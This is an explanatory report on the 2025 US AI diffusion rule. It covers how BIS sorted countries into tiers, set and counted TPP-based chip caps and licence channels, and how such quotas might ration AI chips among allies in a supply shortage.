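# Country quotas for AI chips: the 2025 US diffusion rule and how allies could ration chips in a shortage

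## How the United States can limit AI chips country by country

A country quota for AI chips limits how much AI computing hardware buyers in a country may obtain. The main example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The bureau (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls on chips. The rule put close allies in a first tier without country caps, most other countries in a middle tier with caps, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in a barred tier, where buyers could expect refusal. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, and it never enforced the caps.

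Much of the legal and technical system behind the caps is still in place. In principle, the United States could instead use it to share out chips among friendly countries if new supply collapsed. No government has yet rationed AI chips between countries in this way. How well the system would work depends on details, starting with the chips and the few places that make them.

### The chips and where they come from

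An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, as AI training and use require. An ordinary processor is built to work quickly through a few complicated streams of instructions. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known accelerators.

Four US companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) lead in designing accelerators, and all four rely on other firms to manufacture them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the three inputs that have been hardest to get. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic wafers, the silicon that does the computing. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and supplies it fast enough to keep the logic busy. TSMC then joins the two through advanced packaging. Its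 method, CoWoS, places the logic and memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

TSMC leads contract chipmaking, and its share is higher still for advanced chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the research firm TrendForce's estimate that TSMC holds 72.5% of the whole contract market, which includes many older and simpler chips. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at more than 90%, with most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. Epoch AI also finds that TSMC has the vast majority of capacity at the 3- and 5-nanometre process generations and essentially controls CoWoS packaging.

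TSMC is building plants in Arizona, but they do not yet supply chips independently of Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first plant was increasing production in July 2026. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Arizona-made GB300 chips are still flown to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan's plants stopped, Arizona could probably keep making wafers for a while without being able to turn many of them into finished accelerators.

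Supply was tight before any such emergency. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory took its place during 2025, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three suppliers effectively sold out. Logic has been easier to get because AI chips use a small share of it. By one Epoch AI estimate, the four big designers consumed over 90% of packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. A designer short of logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker for them, but for packaging or memory it was mostly bidding against other AI companies and could gain only what one of them lost.

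### Export licences and how officials decide them

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular shipment or set of shipments. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and specifies which destinations and users require a seller to apply for a licence for each item. The requirement can apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, or transfers between users within a foreign country. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for qualifying sales to proceed without an application.

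When an export requires a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy, which BIS publishes in advance. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless something about the application gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they start out leaning neither way. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them that the case is exceptional. Under a policy of denial, they refuse, and the applicant has little to gain from arguing.

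The diffusion rule combined these policies to make a quota. Applications to ship to first-tier countries carried a presumption of approval, as did applications for a middle-tier country that still had room under its cap. Once the licences for a middle-tier country added up to its cap, BIS was to review further applications for that country under a policy of denial. Applications for the barred tier faced a presumption of denial. Legally, the cap was a running total at which the review policy changed, so BIS could operate it without buying, storing or distributing chips.

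BIS can also change a review policy quickly, since it does not have to amend the list of controlled chips. It did so in January 2026 with the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Washington could likewise tighten or loosen a quota within weeks, so a foreign government that had planned its data centres around a presumption of approval could not be sure of keeping it.

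### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule brings chips made abroad under US export law when US technology was used to make them. BIS uses the rule to claim authority over sales of chips that may never enter the United States, such as an accelerator that Nvidia designs in California, TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan, and a server company ships to a buyer in Brazil.

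The rule covers a chip only if it meets two tests. One concerns the product. The chip, or the computer containing it, must be of a listed advanced type and have a specified link to American technology. Either it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology or has a major component that is. Because leading chip plants everywhere use American tools and chip designers use American software, it would be very hard to make a competitive accelerator that escaped this test. The rule reaches even Chinese designs. BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

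The other test is the chip's destination, which BIS defined in the diffusion rule as "any location worldwide". A listed chip that passes the product test is therefore under US law wherever the seller knows it is going. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it removed most of the diffusion rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a major development.

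A chip can be subject to US export law without needing a licence. US rules cover a Taiwan-made accelerator shipped to an ordinary German company, but the seller does not currently need a licence, as it would to ship the same chip to a Brazilian company. In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. BIS exempted companies with a US parent if sellers file certain reports. The rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with other senior officials, add more countries.

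Washington could therefore probably bring back a cap on a given country without any new claim of jurisdiction. It would need to require a licence for that country and add a numerical limit to its policy for reviewing applications. The foreign direct product rule does not give the United States physical control of the chips. The chips in this example stay in Taiwan until someone ships them, and the United States exercises its authority over them through the companies involved, which have strong reasons to stay on good terms with American suppliers, customers and regulators.

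### Counting computing power

A cap needs a unit. A plain count of chips would be a poor one, since a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one and buyers would simply order the biggest. US rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which for practical purposes is:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each operation in bits

(The regulation counts multiply-accumulate operations and doubles them. This gives the same result as data sheets, which normally count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition.) The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length makes scores in different formats roughly comparable. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest one counts.

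Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. The figure of 1,979 is for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip processes every number. Makers often advertise a "sparse" figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Calculating TPP from the sparse figure gives double the correct value.

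Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts Google's newer TPUv7 chip at about 2.3 times the H100's rate of 8-bit operations. That is about 4,550 trillion operations a second, or about 36,400 TPP.

TPP can be added up across any mixture of chips, which is what makes it usable as a quota:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 |
| One TPUv7 | 36,400 |
| 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million |
| 1,000 TPUv7s | 36.4 million |
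| 15 million H100s | 237 billion |

A country allowed 100 million TPP could thus take about 6,300 H100s, 2,750 TPUv7s, or a mix of the two. The diffusion rule's basic cap of 790 million TPP comes to roughly 50,000 H100s. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the total for the world's AI chips, 237 billion TPP. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January 2026 that these chips together had at least the computing power of 15 million H100s. Epoch AI builds such totals from company accounts and analysts' estimates, and its uncertainty range for a single type of chip is often about twofold, so the 237 billion is best read as an order of magnitude.

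TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance, and Epoch AI cautions that real performance can differ from the specifications. TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100 but far more memory, so a TPP quota counts the two equally, although many users would pay much more for the H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading designers' chips. These limitations would matter more in a shortage. If memory were the scarce input, two countries with equal TPP allowances could end up with hardware of quite different value.

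### A ceiling is not a ration

Everything described so far produces ceilings. A ceiling is the most a country may buy. A ration is a share of a limited supply that the country is meant to receive. Take a year in which factories deliver only 10,000 accelerators:

- Ceiling: Country A may buy up to 50,000, but richer buyers take all 10,000 and it gets none.
- Ration: Country A is to receive 2,000 of the 10,000, whatever other buyers offer.

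In the ceiling case, everyone has followed the rules, but the cap no longer matters because it is far above what Country A could obtain.

BIS now caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the volume of that chip shipped to customers in the United States. The cap is one of the conditions BIS attached to its January 2026 change for China, as set out in the Federal Register. It rises and falls with American purchases, but it does not guarantee chips to any Chinese buyer. Another condition comes a little closer to rationing, because it requires the exporter to show that production for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. That gives American customers priority over Chinese ones, though it does not reserve a set number of chips for anyone.

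An export licence permits a company to sell chips but does not oblige it to. BIS can leave more chips for some countries by refusing licences for others, but the sellers decide which of the remaining buyers get them, and will presumably favour their largest customers and highest bidders. A government that wanted a particular ally to receive a set number of chips would need some further power over the companies that make and sell them.

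### Dates

- January 2025: BIS issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, meaning one that takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives 13 January as the date it took effect and 15 January as the date of publication. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 for certain provisions.
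- May 2025: On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime.
- November 2026: On 19 November BIS published the interim final rule that formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the country caps. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, along with a licence exception for chip manufacturing. Readers who look up the text will find "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules had "AI". BIS changed the term to follow an executive order, and the chips are the same.

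## Sorting countries into tiers

Before officials can set country quotas, they have to decide which countries need a limit. In the diffusion rule, BIS listed the countries it trusted most, used an existing list for those it meant to refuse, and put all the others in a middle tier.

### Who was in each tier

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from one of these places could buy accelerators for a data centre in any of them without a licence or a limit on quantity. The buyer first had to sign a one-time certificate, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The certificate included a promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the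 first tier without BIS's permission.

The barred tier consists of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others, most of which buy few accelerators. Law firms' summaries of the group differ slightly, including on Cyprus, an EU member. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) and Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) include it, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* does not.

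All other countries, about 150 by the count in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), went into the middle tier. They had little in common. Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU, while Switzerland is neutral and rich. Israel is a close US military partner with a large chip-design industry. India has more than 1.4 billion people, and Washington has courted it as a counterweight to China. Singapore is a trading hub that quickly re-exports much of the electronics it imports. The United Arab Emirates wants to become a major AI power and has the money to buy chips in very large numbers.

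The rule changed more for some middle-tier countries than for others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, traces the rule to 2023 controls that extended US chip restrictions beyond China to countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Buyers in the UAE therefore already needed licences, and the rule mainly added a limit on quantity. Polish buyers had not needed licences before, so both the licences and the limit were new to them.

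### Headquarters as well as destination

BIS looked at both where a chip was going and where the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Without the headquarters test, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Germany and order chips as a German buyer. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS believed that Chinese companies had already been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the earlier controls.

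The two tests together worked roughly as follows:

| Ultimate headquarters | Data centre in the first tier | Data centre in the middle tier |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | No licence needed | Licence with approval presumed, or universal validated end user status |
| Middle tier | Licence with approval presumed, though a cap might apply | Licence with approval presumed up to the cap, or national validated end user status |
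| Barred tier | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |

A validated end user is a data-centre company that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without individual licences. Universal status was for companies from first-tier countries and covered many countries, while national status covered one country at a time.

A US cloud company that wants to build a data centre in Poland has to apply for a licence or become a universal validated end user, because the licence-free route covers only data centres inside the first tier. With universal status, it can ship chips to Poland after giving BIS 180 days' notice of the new site. It must keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and it can put no more than 25% outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any one country there. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in Poland,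 which is more than the country's entire basic cap of about 50,000. Chips that arrive this way do not count toward the cap, as Mayer Brown explains.

A supplier needs a licence to ship AI chips to a Polish company building in Germany, even though Germany has no cap and a German company could get the same chips without a licence. This is because the licence-free route excludes companies with headquarters outside the first tier. The supplier must also attach a purchase order to the application, so the Polish company has to agree to buy the chips, at least conditionally, before it knows whether the licence will be granted.

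It is unclear whether Poland's cap would then apply. One paragraph of the rule presumes approval for any shipment to a first-tier country. Another subjects companies from the middle tier to the country caps wherever they build. BIS planned to count chips by the destination on the licence, here Germany, which suggests the cap would not apply. But Gibson Dunn reads the first tier as excluding companies from elsewhere, even those located in a first-tier country. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody had to settle the question.

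The third case is a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Malaysia was in the middle tier, but because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, BIS would presume denial even if Malaysia had room left under its cap. The subsidiary also could not become a validated end user or use the exception for small orders.

The advanced chip license requirement for entities headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country predates the diffusion rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the original requirement to November 2023. The diffusion rule moved it to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS has since confirmed that it does.

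### The criteria BIS gave

In the rule's preamble, which Gibson Dunn quotes, BIS gave two reasons for its choice of first-tier countries. Their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies". Diversion here means reselling or smuggling chips to users the United States wants to keep from having them. These governments had also created conditions in which companies would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. The White House gave much the same explanation when it announced the rule.

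Neither stated reason includes a threshold, so outsiders cannot check the choice country by country, but they can compare the first tier with other lists.

Alliances with the United States do not explain how countries were sorted. Of NATO's 32 members, 13 were in the first tier, counting the United States. The other 19, including Poland, Portugal, Türkiye and the three Baltic states, were in the middle tier, as was the Philippines, which has its own defence treaty with the United States. Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States, were in the first tier.

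Export controls explain more of the sorting. In December 2024, six weeks before it published the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 33 countries that it exempted from certain licence requirements for chipmaking equipment. The list included 16 of the 18 foreign members of the first tier, all except South Korea and Taiwan. But BIS put the other 17 countries on the list in the middle tier.

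| Country | Tier in 2025 | Defence treaty with the US | On the December 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | First | No | Yes |
| South Korea | First | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | First | No | No |
| Poland | Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Middle | No | Yes |
| Israel | Middle | No | No |
| India | Middle | No | No |
| Singapore | Middle | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle | No | No |

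This test is imperfect because a country can handle chipmaking equipment carefully and still lack controls on AI chips or on cloud access to them. Gibson Dunn thinks the US government believed the middle-tier countries all lacked such controls. Even so, Poland ranks below Taiwan despite passing both tests in the table, while Taiwan passes neither, which suggests that something else counted. PISM (2025), a Polish foreign policy institute, calls the classification unclear and questions the omission of Israel, Switzerland and many EU countries from the top tier.

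A wish to keep the first tier small was probably one factor in how countries were sorted. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a second aim of the rule was for the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and run the most capable AI systems. A country could prevent every case of smuggling and still work against that aim by building very large data centres of its own. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly describes the rule as an attempt to balance several competing aims in a single formula. The aim of keeping control would help to explain why the first tier was small, but not why it included Spain and left out Portugal.

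### A border through the single market

Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Press accounts, including Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies US restricts AI chip exports to Poland* (2025), put the other 17 in the middle tier. If Cyprus was in Country Group D:5, only 16 were in the middle tier, and the rule split the EU across all three tiers.

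The EU is a single market, so a company in Germany can normally send goods to Poland without customs checks. Under the diffusion rule, a German company would have needed US permission to move accelerators from its Munich data centre to its Warsaw one, because the move would have been a re-export from the first tier to the middle tier. Border officials would not ordinarily have checked for that permission, so BIS would have had to rely on the company's signed certificate and the company's fear of losing future supplies.

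European governments could not easily have helped enforce the American caps. EU law generally bars member states from limiting the quantity of goods they trade with one another, with exceptions for purposes such as public security. A German authority that stopped chips bound for Poland to protect an American cap could have expected a challenge in court.

The split would also have given companies reasons to move. A Polish start-up that expected to need many chips could have set up its parent company in the Netherlands, and a data-centre developer choosing between Poland and Germany could have picked Germany to avoid the limit. Euronews (2025) reported experts' concerns that the rule did not treat Europe as one market, and the European Commission objected publicly on the day BIS published it. Polish government sources told Brussels Signal that the country was using less than 10% of its new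 limit, so the immediate effect on Poland would have been small.

BIS could have treated the EU as one unit, either in the first tier or with one large cap. That would have fit the EU's single market and its common export-control law. But national authorities issue the licences and national customs services check the goods, and they are unlikely to all be equally good at it. If chips can move freely within the EU, the risk for all 27 members depends on the country with the weakest controls.

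### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest alternative is to put every treaty ally in the first tier. Anyone can check such a list, it changes slowly, and it rewards countries that have accepted obligations to the United States. CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* makes a similar case for Poland and the Baltic states, which it calls key front-line states. But a defence treaty has little to do with whether a country's customs officers can spot a false invoice. A strict version would also leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the chips.

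A country's export-control record is closer to what BIS said it wanted, and governments can improve it. CEPA relies on it too, noting that Poland and the Baltic states take part in key export-control systems and have committed to preventing diversion. But the record is harder to measure than alliance, because while a country's laws are easy to find, how well it enforces them may become clear only after chips have been diverted.

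Officials could instead start from the evidence of diversion and restrict only the countries where it seems most likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this in November 2026, when it singled out Singapore and four other countries. This approach leaves most buyers alone, a considerable advantage over a system that caps 150 countries. But smugglers can move to countries that aren't on the list. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an analysis of the decision to repeal the diffusion rule, observed that Washington had imposed controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China, and that smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. A list based on past smuggling is therefore likely to be somewhat out of date by the time officials publish it. It also falls hard on trading hubs, which handle a great deal of legitimate business alongside any smuggled goods.

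The remaining option is to favour countries that help make the chips. This would explain South Korea and Taiwan, the two first-tier members missing from BIS's December list. The Netherlands and Japan would also have a strong claim, because their companies make equipment that the leading chip plants depend on. US controls need these governments' cooperation to work, and uncapped access gives them a reason to cooperate. This principle is less comfortable than the others because it rewards bargaining power rather than good conduct, and the two sometimes conflict. Malaysia, for example, is a major centre for packaging and testing chips, but it is also one of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk. New Zealand and Norway would have no obvious claim to the first tier on this basis.

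### Government assurances

BIS could raise a middle-tier country's cap, to as much as double, if the country gave assurances to the US government. According to the White House, these arrangements would align the country's work on export controls, technology security and clean energy with that of the United States. Clean energy has no obvious connection to smuggling, so its inclusion suggests that officials saw the larger cap partly as something to trade.

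The rule said a cap "may be increased up to 100%", so the increase was not automatic and BIS would decide its size. A separate paragraph next to the first-tier list was to name the countries that had given assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the rule.

Assurances also affected individual companies. One passage of the rule required an arrangement between the two governments before a company could become a national validated end user, while another provided only that the United States might seek assurances before approving one. If either government withdrew from an arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of the national validated end users it covered and stop companies with universal status from operating in that country. A Polish data-centre company could therefore have met every security requirement and still lost its access because of a dispute between the Polish and US governments.

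Assurances did not move a country into the first tier. With assurances, Poland would still have had a cap, though a higher one, and a Polish company building in Germany would still have needed a licence. BIS could have added Poland to the first tier by amending the list, but the assurances did not oblige it to.

### Which criteria would suit a shortage

The 2025 tiers sorted countries mainly by how far BIS trusted them with chips. If supply collapsed, officials would also have to decide which trusted countries should go without. The tiers would be of little help with that decision because they placed no country limit on the United States, Japan, Germany or any other member of the first tier. Tighter limits on countries such as Poland, which was using less than a tenth of its allowance, would free very few chips. To free many, a ration would have to apply inside the first tier, including to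 American buyers.

Diversion control would still make sense as a condition of entry, because scarcity would raise the price a smuggler could get, and every smuggled chip would come out of the partners' own supply. But it would not make sense to base a country's share on its diversion record, since Ireland and Germany could have equally clean records and need very different amounts of computing power.

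In a shortage, a treaty alliance with the United States should probably count for more than it did in the 2025 rule. Allied armed forces and intelligence services might need computing power in the same crisis that cut off the chips, and a government that asked its own companies to wait could cite the treaty as the reason. It would then be hard to justify leaving 19 NATO members out of the top tier, as the 2025 rule did. Officials would need another reason to include Taiwan, and they would surely have one if an attack on Taiwan had caused the shortage.

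The case for rewarding countries in the supply chain would be stronger still in a shortage. South Korea could help to end the shortage by making more memory, or deepen it by keeping memory for its own companies. If the United States offered South Korea a poor share of the finished chips, South Korea would have a reason to hold back the memory those chips need. The same goes for countries that make the equipment needed to rebuild production elsewhere. But a country's role in the supply chain doesn't measure its need for chips. A country with no chip industry may have hospitals and power grids that depend on AI services, and the 2025 criteria would have given it no credit for that.

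The headquarters test would need the most rethinking. It is a reasonable guide to who controls a chip, which is what matters for keeping chips away from Chinese companies. But to ration chips, officials would have to decide whether those in an American company's Warsaw data centre came out of Poland's share or America's. If they counted them against Poland, part of the Polish share could end up serving customers elsewhere. If they counted them against the United States, Poland could receive its full share and rent the American chips as well.

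## Setting and counting the caps

From 2025 to 2027, BIS could license a total of up to 790 million TPP of accelerators, or about 50,000 H100s, for each middle-tier country. India therefore had the same cap as Malta, which has fewer than 600,000 people.

### How the basic cap worked

The cap was cumulative over the whole period. If BIS licensed 20,000 H100s for a country in 2025 and 25,000 in 2026, it could license only 5,000 more in 2027. Any unused allowance carried over to the next year. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, according to the regulation's text in AGORA, so a country that had bought heavily in 2024 kept those chips on top of its cap, while one that started late got no extra allowance to catch up.

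Government assurances could raise the cap to as much as 1,580 million TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. Above that limit, the policy of denial applied, although the rule's preamble described a presumption of denial for certain large quantities, which would have been slightly less strict. BIS planned to review the figures every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it published none for the years after 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page for companies, cites changes in security needs, world politics and the AI industry as the reason.

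The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have kept the caps low on purpose. It wrote in the rule's preamble that they would limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to qualify as validated end users. It expected buyers within the caps to be able to develop any AI model short of the most advanced. A company with bigger plans would have to accept BIS's security conditions in return for a separate limit.

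### Chips that did not count toward the cap

The largest separate limit was for national validated end users. Each had its own limit in each country where it had approval, and the limit rose every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Limit for one company in one country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
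| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These are also running totals. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026. After that the limit rose by about 50,000 H100s a quarter, so each quarter one approved company gained as much room as the basic cap gave its whole country for three years. BIS apparently worked in round numbers of H100s, since 633 million TPP is exactly 40,000 chips at 15,825 TPP each and 5,064 million is exactly 320,000. It set the limits one generation behind what it thought necessary to train the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

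A universal validated end user could put at most 25% of its computing power outside the first tier, and at most 7% in any one country there. It therefore needed at least four middle-tier countries to use the full 25%, for instance three at 7% and one at 4%. Because the limits were percentages of the company's total, they rose as it grew. Once it had reached 7% in a country, it could add one more chip there for about every 13 it added elsewhere.

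Small orders were also exempt. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and the White House said that these orders would not count against national caps. It expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group's subsidiaries would share a single allowance. The buyer had to sign a statement before the first delivery and tell BIS when it had used up the year's allowance. The seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment, and notify it before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

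Finally, private companies did not need a licence to receive chips if they were developing, making or storing them before sending them on to the final customer. Without this exception, a country such as Malaysia, which packages and tests many chips for export, might have used up its cap on hardware it was only handling for others.

### What one country could host

Malaysia shows how much these channels add up to. In 2025 CSIS described it as on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and listed it among the economies that the rule would hurt. Suppose that by the end of 2027:

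- Malaysia has given assurances and BIS has doubled its cap.
- One Malaysian company is a national validated end user.
- Three American cloud companies are universal validated end users, and each owns computing power equal to 1 million H100s.
- Twenty other buyers have used the whole small-order allowance in each of the three years.

| Channel | Calculation (million TPP) | Total (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
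|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, doubled | 2 × 790 | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user | 1 × 5,064 | 5,064 | 320,000 |
| Three universal validated end users | 3 × 7% of 15,800 | 3,318 | 210,000 |
| Twenty small buyers | 20 × 26.9 × 3 years | 1,614 | 102,000 |
| All channels | | 11,576 | 733,000 |

Malaysia could then host nearly 15 times its basic cap, as well as any chips it had before 2025. BIS did not limit the number of validated companies per country, so a second national company would add another 320,000 H100s. Even without assurances or validated companies, the basic cap and purchases by the twenty small buyers would allow about 152,000 H100s, three times the basic cap alone.

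These are legal maximums, and Malaysia would probably have run short of electricity, money or available chips before reaching them. BIS could also have kept the total lower by approving few companies. It promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days where appropriate, but it set no such deadline for national status, which mattered most to Malaysian companies.

Malaysians also would not control all of this hardware, because the American companies would own 210,000 of the 733,000 H100s and could use them to serve customers elsewhere. The country cap limited what ordinary Malaysian buyers could own more than what Malaysia could host, so it is a poor guide to how much computing power the country would have in a shortage.

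### Faster chips use up the cap sooner

Because BIS fixed the caps in TPP, they cover fewer chips as each chip gets faster. The last row of this table is a hypothetical chip with five times the H100's score:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips under the basic cap | Chips for a national validated end user in 2027 | Small-order allowance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 320,000 | 1,700 |
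| TPUv7 | 36,400 | 21,700 | 139,000 | 740 |
| Hypothetical chip | 79,000 | 10,000 | 64,000 | 340 |

A country that buys 10,000 of the hypothetical chips gets the same peak computing power as one that buys 50,000 H100s, so it loses nothing at first. But its share of the world's computing power falls as others buy more. The basic cap was about a third of 1% of Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of the total computing power of the world's AI chips. If that total doubled and the cap stayed the same, the share would halve. Universal validated end users would not have this problem, because their limit was 7% of a total and would rise as that total grew.

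A chip's TPP can also rise without making the chip faster for a particular buyer, because TPP counts only the chip's best number format. Suppose a chip scores 16,000 in both 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and its maker speeds up only the 4-bit arithmetic by half. Its TPP rises to 24,000, and the cap covers about 33,000 chips instead of 49,000. A buyer who uses only 8-bit arithmetic can then buy a third fewer chips, each no faster than before.

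BIS could have avoided some of this by setting the cap as a share of a quantity that changes with the market, as it later did for China with a 50% limit tied to American purchases (Federal Register, 2026). Such a limit does not go out of date when chips improve. But it gives foreign buyers less certainty, because they cannot know next year's limit until American customers have placed their orders. With a fixed cap, Malaysia would at least have known in January 2025 what it could buy through 2027.

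### How BIS planned to count

BIS planned to count the chips using licence applications. The seller would file a separate application for each country, add up the TPP of all the chips in the application and attach the purchase order. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the order, which would stop sellers from reserving part of a cap for customers they had not yet found. BIS would then add the licensed TPP to the country's total and publish that total on a public dashboard.

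BIS described what it was counting in three ways, and they do not give the same answer. The regulation counts the TPP that BIS has licensed. The preamble and the public web page refer to exports and re-exports. The regulation also calls the cap a "permitted cumulative installed base", which suggests chips that are actually in the country. Suppose BIS has licensed 50,000 H100s for Malaysia, sellers have shipped 40,000 of them, and 38,000 still work:

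- Counting licences, the cap is full.
- Counting shipments, there is room for 10,000 more.
- Counting working chips, there is room for 12,000 more.

BIS would presumably have used the first method, because it is the one in the regulation and the dashboard listed "TPP licensed to date". It is also the easiest, since BIS issues the licences itself.

The start date of the count was less clear. On 15 January 2025, BIS's web page gave it as 1 January, but by 10 February BIS had changed it to 13 January, the day the rule took effect. Those twelve days make little difference, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, and that delay could have mattered more. BIS could count chips for the UAE from January because buyers there already needed licences. In Poland, a count of licences would have missed any chips that buyers received before 15 May.

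Licences for these chips would generally last one year, compared with four years for most goods. BIS already used the one-year period for goods it controls because they are in short supply. A short licence discourages hoarding, but the regulation has no procedure for returning the TPP to the country if the licence expires before the seller delivers. It would be sensible for officials to subtract that TPP from the country's running total. Otherwise, a country could use up its cap on chips that never arrived, most often when supply was tight and buyers were waiting longest.

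Reselling a chip within the same middle-tier country could also require a licence. If BIS added every licence to the total, it would count that chip twice.

### Inventories and lost chips

BIS asked for more information from validated end users. Twice a year, they had to report their chip inventories and the dates they received the chips, and national companies also had to list their customers. All validated end users had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect their sites. A company applying for national status had to explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

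The rule set two timetables for these reports. One part required inventories by 15 January and 15 July, and another required a count of chips at each facility by 1 February and 1 August. Companies could have met both, but BIS would have had to reconcile two sets of figures for the same chips, taken a few weeks apart.

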